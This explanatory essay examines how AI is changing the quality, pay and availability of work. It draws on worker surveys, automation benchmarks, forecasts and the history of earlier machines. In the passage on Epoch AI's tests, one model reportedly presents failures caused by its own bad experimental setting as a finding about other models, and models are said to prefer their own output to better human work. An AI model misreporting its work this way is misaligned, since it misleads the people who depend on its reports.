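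In other workplaces, people keep the time AI saves them. Donghyun Suh and Samil Oh found in a February 2026 paper that AI cut Korean workers' hours by 3.8 percent (about an hour and a half of a 40-hour week) and had almost no link to output, because workers took the gain as leisure on the job. Wilson (2026), in *Does AI make work more enjoyable?*, mentions the paper alongside newer American surveys. The result differs from the technology company's because a Korean office worker with fixed duties can finish early and say nothing, whereas a programmer with a long list of things she has always wanted to build will start on the next one. Employers who notice the spare time may fill it with more work.

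A survey from October 2026 seems to support the claim that AI adds work. *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 85 percent of more than 6,000 office workers around the world were doing more of at least one type of work than a year earlier, while 35 percent said some part of their work had shrunk. Half or slightly more said they spent more time on strategic planning, analysis and creative work, and 40 percent said the same of routine tasks.

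Those figures come from Jabra, which sells headsets and cameras for meetings and whose report concludes that "meeting-based collaboration is the work". They describe changes over a year, and AI is only one of the things that changed. People who say they are doing more of everything must be working longer or faster, or else overstating the increase from memory. The survey is consistent with work becoming more intense, but it adds little to what Ranganathan and Ye observed directly.

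### Who says AI made the job better

The clearest direct support for the optimistic claim in any recent survey comes from *Better Work, More to Learn*, which the online job marketplace ZipRecruiter published on October 26, 2026. It surveyed more than 1,500 American workers. Wilson reports that 52.6 percent said AI had made their work more enjoyable and only 5.5 percent said it had made it less so. The workers were judging the change from memory, but the result is still hard to dismiss entirely.

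Among senior leaders, 76.5 percent said AI had improved their satisfaction with work, compared with 39.8 percent of entry-level employees. The figures for training were 83.5 and 45.3 percent. ZipRecruiter's economist argues that lack of training holds junior workers back. Senior people may also benefit more because they choose which tasks to give to AI, something junior people often don't do.

Other answers were less positive. Half of the workers said their employer now expected more output from them, and 44.6 percent said AI was making their technical skills outdated faster. Almost a third, 30.5 percent, wanted less AI in their next job. Only 5.5 percent said AI had made work less enjoyable, so at least a quarter of all respondents wanted less AI even though they hadn't reported enjoying work less because of it. They may worry about their skills or job security, which a question about enjoyment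 doesn't cover.

Optimism about the future is even more concentrated. The payroll company ADP surveyed more than 39,000 workers in 36 markets for *Half of Global Workforce Using AI Weekly* (2026). Among knowledge workers, 22 percent believe AI will have a positive effect on their job responsibilities, compared with 9 percent of people doing skilled tasks. Only 6 percent of people doing repetitive tasks believe this, although they have the most drudgery that AI might take over.

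Vendors tend to describe a more general improvement. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) argues that as AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, take over more of the work, people gain more room to direct it and make decisions. Microsoft surveyed 20,000 workers for the report, but it also sells AI agents. Managers told the OECD something similar about scheduling software. In both cases, the claim is easier to believe for the people who direct the software than for those who used to do the work it took over.

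Employers' answers suggest that some of the harm falls on people who don't yet have the job. In ZipRecruiter's *More Jobs, Higher Bar* (2026), 31 percent of employers said AI had raised the experience they required for entry-level positions. ZipRecruiter also reports that AI is taking over the basic tasks that used to teach newcomers a business. Insurers removed similar ways of learning the business in the 1980s.

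This seems to conflict with the results from customer support, where beginners gained the most. An AI assistant can help beginners learn a job faster, and an employer can respond by hiring more of them, or can let AI do their tasks and hire only people who already know the work. The 31 percent is a rough figure, because employers in the ZipRecruiter survey were describing their own hiring and there was no comparison group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied beginners who had already been hired, and a survey of workers also misses those who weren't.

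## Whether the past can guide expectations for AI

The evidence on AI and jobs covers only four years, and much of it concerns systems that are now outdated. Anyone predicting what work will be like in ten years therefore has to rely partly on what earlier machines did. People often infer that automation will make work better because it did so before, but that inference needs three premises.

1. AI will leave people the same kind of tasks that earlier machines left them.
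2. Employers will still need people to do those tasks.
3. Employers will organize the work as they did before.

If all three hold, the remaining work should turn out roughly as it has in the past. Those results were mixed, with poor jobs for frame tenders and keypunch operators and better ones for Cabot Bank's exceptions clerks.

### Which past to compare

Schneider and Vipond make the fullest case for history as a guide. They complain that popular books on automation usually offer a short history in which some workers lose their jobs, new jobs appear, and most people are better off by the middle of the nineteenth century. Such books say little about how people adapted or what happened to particular families and towns. Older episodes also have the advantage over recent ones of being finished. Researchers can follow hand spinning from its peak to its disappearance, while the effects of computers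 are still unfolding and hard to separate from those of trade and offshoring.

Schneider and Vipond also think AI resembles the first industrial revolution more than it resembles recent computing. The industrial revolution may have displaced workers on a scale unmatched since. Its inventors set out to replace human muscle and dexterity, much as AI developers now aim to replace human pattern recognition and routine decisions. Schneider and Vipond think digital technology since about 1970, by contrast, mostly helped workers. They say the parallel with AI holds only "if futurists are to be believed". To show why the choice of period matters, they imagine an economist in 1750 with excellent recent data and modern statistical tools who still could not have predicted the next hundred years.

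That is a good argument against projecting from the years 1980 to 2018, but it also counts against projecting from any other period, since a thorough knowledge of earlier centuries would not have helped the economist of 1750 either. The point about scale is partly circular. If the reason for choosing the industrial revolution is that AI will displace a great many people, the comparison can suggest what would happen to people in that case, but it can't be evidence that the displacement will occur.

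The history is useful on that narrower question. Schneider and Vipond cite Vipond's research on British bootmaking, where mechanization eliminated about 150,000 jobs in the nineteenth century and created about 142,000. But the bootmakers who lost their jobs did not move into the new ones.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet as a "normal" technology that can still transform society. Manufacturers who adopted electricity generally wanted more educated workers, so comparing AI to electricity encourages a milder forecast than comparing it to hand spinning. The choice of comparison can therefore determine much of a forecast before the forecaster examines AI itself.

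### What AI leaves undone

The premise about tasks is the most doubtful. AI now does many of the tasks that earlier software left to people because nobody could write them down as rules. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's description of one of its recent models, lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and organizing a calendar, the chores optimists have in mind. But it also lists doing online research, drafting summaries, analysing scientific data, and building a website and checking that it works.

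*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much remote work AI can finish by itself. It uses 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers, had already completed in fields including architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI gets the brief and the files, and human evaluators judge whether its result is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

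In October 2025 the best AI agent passed 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026 the best score was 16.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November 2026 the best score was 41.3 percent, which the AI company Anthropic reported for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

These are shares of self-contained projects, not of jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with people or physical labour, and those whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They excluded this work because it is hard to grade, not because AI had failed at it. They also made sure that each brief contained everything needed to do the project, whereas in an ordinary job, finding out what the client wants is part of the work.

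In a test closer to ordinary employment, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65 percent of the criteria Epoch AI would apply to an employee. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment with a setting so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement.

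The following month, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they are not yet good replacements for the person who checks the work.

Such scores can understate progress when a test leaves out tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI dropped the task of making a basic chart from its October test because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

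Computers took over tasks that people could write down as rules. AI seems to be taking over tasks that have a clear brief and a result somebody can check. That leaves people to decide what to ask for, judge the results, do physical work and deal with other people. Studies of earlier machines are a weak guide to whether people will like this mix of work. Deciding what to ask for might be the best part of a job, but judging the results could mean correcting drafts all day.

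The boundary between what computers can and cannot do is also moving faster. The need for explicit rules limited computers for decades, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by nearly 39 points in 13 months. AI may be doing today's remaining tasks by the time workers have trained for them. Schneider and Vipond similarly suggest that generative AI may have made the coding bootcamps of the 2010s a poor investment.

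### Whether employers will still need people

Two essays published on November 10, 2026 give very different answers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expect that in 2027 there will be AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

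Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and from this Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. The estimate covers only one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland's group had given a speed-up this large by November a chance of less than 4 percent. That is a reason to take the speed-up seriously, but also to be wary of the group's models.

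Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will set the pace at which it changes society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years unless regulators find a faster way to test the drugs. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced.

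Both essays could be right about offices for several years, because Lifland and colleagues forecast what AI will be able to do, while Kapoor and colleagues forecast what organizations will do with it. Their real disagreement is about open-ended research. An AI would have to be good at such research to replace the best researchers.

History gives some reason to expect slow change. Schneider and Vipond note that sailing ships stayed in use long into the age of steam, and that water remained a major power source for American manufacturers until the end of the nineteenth century. AT&T took about six decades to replace its manual switchboards. But somebody had to build and pay for every steamship and telephone exchange, whereas an office can start using a new AI model on the day it comes out. Delays this time will probably come more from liability, licensing and habit than from the cost of equipment,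 and it is hard to say how long they will last.

The reason employers keep people also affects how good the remaining jobs are. A radiologist who has to reconcile a scan with a patient's history is doing skilled work. If the law only required a human signature, the same radiologist might spend the day approving reports with no time to question them. Both jobs would count as evidence that employers still need people. But if Lifland and colleagues are right about white-collar work, little office work may remain to study, and the history of hand spinners will be a better guide than that of bookkeepers.

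### How employers will organize the work

The premise that employers will organize work as they did in the past is better supported, but it predicts less than it seems to. The owners of the Lowell and Philadelphia mills used similar machines but offered different pay, security and pace, so organizing work as before will produce varied results. But employers have consistently wanted control. Schneider and Vipond regard this as the root of what made factory work unpleasant, and they see a parallel between assembly lines, which made workers behave more like machines, and Amazon's warehouses. The early mills had to bring people under one roof to control them closely, while employers can now use software to do so at a distance.

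In the past, employers' need for workers often restrained them. That need helped raise pay at Lowell and Ford, and GE suffered for ignoring it at Lynn. If AI can do more of the work, a threat to quit carries less weight, and employers have less reason to make the remaining jobs attractive. Expecting employers to behave as before therefore partly assumes that they will still need people.

Unions and laws can make up for some of that lost bargaining power. Shipping containers threatened dockworkers' jobs by the 1970s, but Schneider and Vipond note that strong unions in some countries resisted layoffs for decades.

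### What carries over

Historical averages are the findings least likely to hold for AI. Schneider and Vipond quote a 2019 OECD report which argued that a large fall in employment was unlikely, partly because earlier technological revolutions had increased employment overall. But there have been only three or four such revolutions, and the effect of each depended on conditions at the time, such as how much more cloth people bought when it became cheap and whether other industries were hiring.

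Mechanisms are more useful because they describe what happens under certain conditions, and we can check whether those conditions still hold. Which of a job's tasks a machine takes affects the job's pay whether the machine is a loom or a language model, as long as people still do some of the tasks. Whoever controls the pace of work will still decide whether saved time becomes rest, better tasks or a higher quota.

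A bookkeeping example shows what the pay mechanism implies for AI. Suppose a bookkeeper's job now has three tasks. She asks suppliers for missing invoices, which takes expertise of 20 on a scale from 1 to 100. She matches payments to invoices, which takes 45, and decides how to treat disputed items, which takes 70. If 100 people each have a different level of expertise from 1 to 100, the 31 people at level 70 or above can do the whole job.

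| What AI does | What the bookkeeper still does | People who qualify, out of 100 | Relative pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over invoice requests and matching | Disputed items | 31 | Rises |
| Takes over disputed items | Invoice requests and matching | 56 | Falls |
| Makes disputed items easier, from 70 to 40 | All three tasks | 56 | Falls |

If AI behaves like earlier software, it will take over the clearly defined tasks. By Autor and Thompson's logic, the bookkeeper then specializes in the hardest task and earns more. If AI is instead better at weighing evidence than at getting a supplier to answer the phone, it will take over the disputed items, and newcomers will push down pay. Epoch AI's tests suggest that AI will take the clearly defined tasks first. A rise in bookkeepers' pay over the next two years would therefore be weak evidence about the five years after that.

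The last row of the table reflects an idea from Althoff and Reichardt's *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (2026). In their model, AI can make people faster at a task, take the task over, or simplify it by lowering the skill it requires. They added simplification because, in experiments, AI tends to help less skilled workers most, as it did in customer support. They estimated how skills affect pay from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979, and used language models to judge how AI would change each task.

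If AI progresses at a moderate pace, the model predicts that average wages will rise by 28 percent and that the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to those at the 10th will fall by 24 percent. Simplification causes most of the narrowing, while the other two effects cause most of the rise in average wages. Those figures assume that every worker uses AI. When Althoff and Reichardt allow for the cost of adopting it, which is highest for less skilled workers, the gain in average wages shrinks to 0.3 percent and the fall in the ratio shrinks to 15 percent. The predicted fall in inequality is therefore much less sensitive to adoption costs than the predicted rise in wages.

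In pay statistics, simplification would look the same as AI taking the hardest task. In both cases in the table, 56 people qualify and pay falls. But with simplification the bookkeeper keeps all three tasks, so her work stays more varied, even if it becomes less challenging.

The model can't show which she would prefer. It gives each occupation a value for everything besides pay, but AI in the model changes only how productive people are, which tasks machines do and how much skill the tasks need. Althoff and Reichardt calculate that AI would be worth as much to current workers as a 15 to 45 percent rise in lifetime wages, and that figure leaves out any change in how a given job feels. The model also assumes that the firm decides how workers divide their time and that workers can't hold the firm to a promise of better tasks. This seems realistic, and it means they couldn't bargain for more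 interesting work even if they were willing to accept lower pay.

In the model, people learn by doing tasks slightly beyond their ability, so when tasks become simpler, people learn less and average skill falls. The model also predicts that administrative occupations will shrink and that construction and manufacturing will become more important. A move from offices to building sites could reverse part of the fall in pain and tiredness that Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl found, even if the building workers earned more.

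### What would favour each view

The forecasts for AI research should be the quickest to check. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI companies will rely mainly on AI for their research by the end of 2027, and AI's scores on open-ended work will catch up with its scores on work that is easy to verify. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, that gap will persist, and the share of office tasks that AI does with little human help will grow slowly even as its test scores rise sharply. Epoch AI's July survey put that share below 7 percent for most tasks. The 2027 forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so a slowdown would leave it untested.

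Pay and employment in occupations exposed to AI will help show which tasks it is taking. If AI mostly takes the easy tasks, pay should rise relative to other jobs, fewer people should qualify, and employers should ask for more experience. Almost a third of employers in ZipRecruiter's survey said they already do. If AI mostly simplifies work or takes the hard tasks, people with less training should enter these occupations and relative pay should fall. To tell simplification apart from the loss of hard tasks, researchers would have to ask workers which tasks they still do.

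If AI's effects resemble those of the first industrial revolution, many displaced workers will spend years in worse jobs or none, even where the number of jobs recovers, and other people will fill the new positions. If they are closer to those of computing, more people will keep their occupations while their tasks change. Employment totals won't show which is happening, but tax or payroll records that follow individuals could begin to show this within a few years.

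To test how much employers' choices still matter, researchers could compare firms that use the same AI system for the same work, and survey their staff about autonomy, workload and interest in the work before and after the system arrives. Large differences between firms would mean managers still have a real choice. If the jobs changed the same way everywhere, the cause would more likely be the technology, or competition that leaves managers little room to choose.
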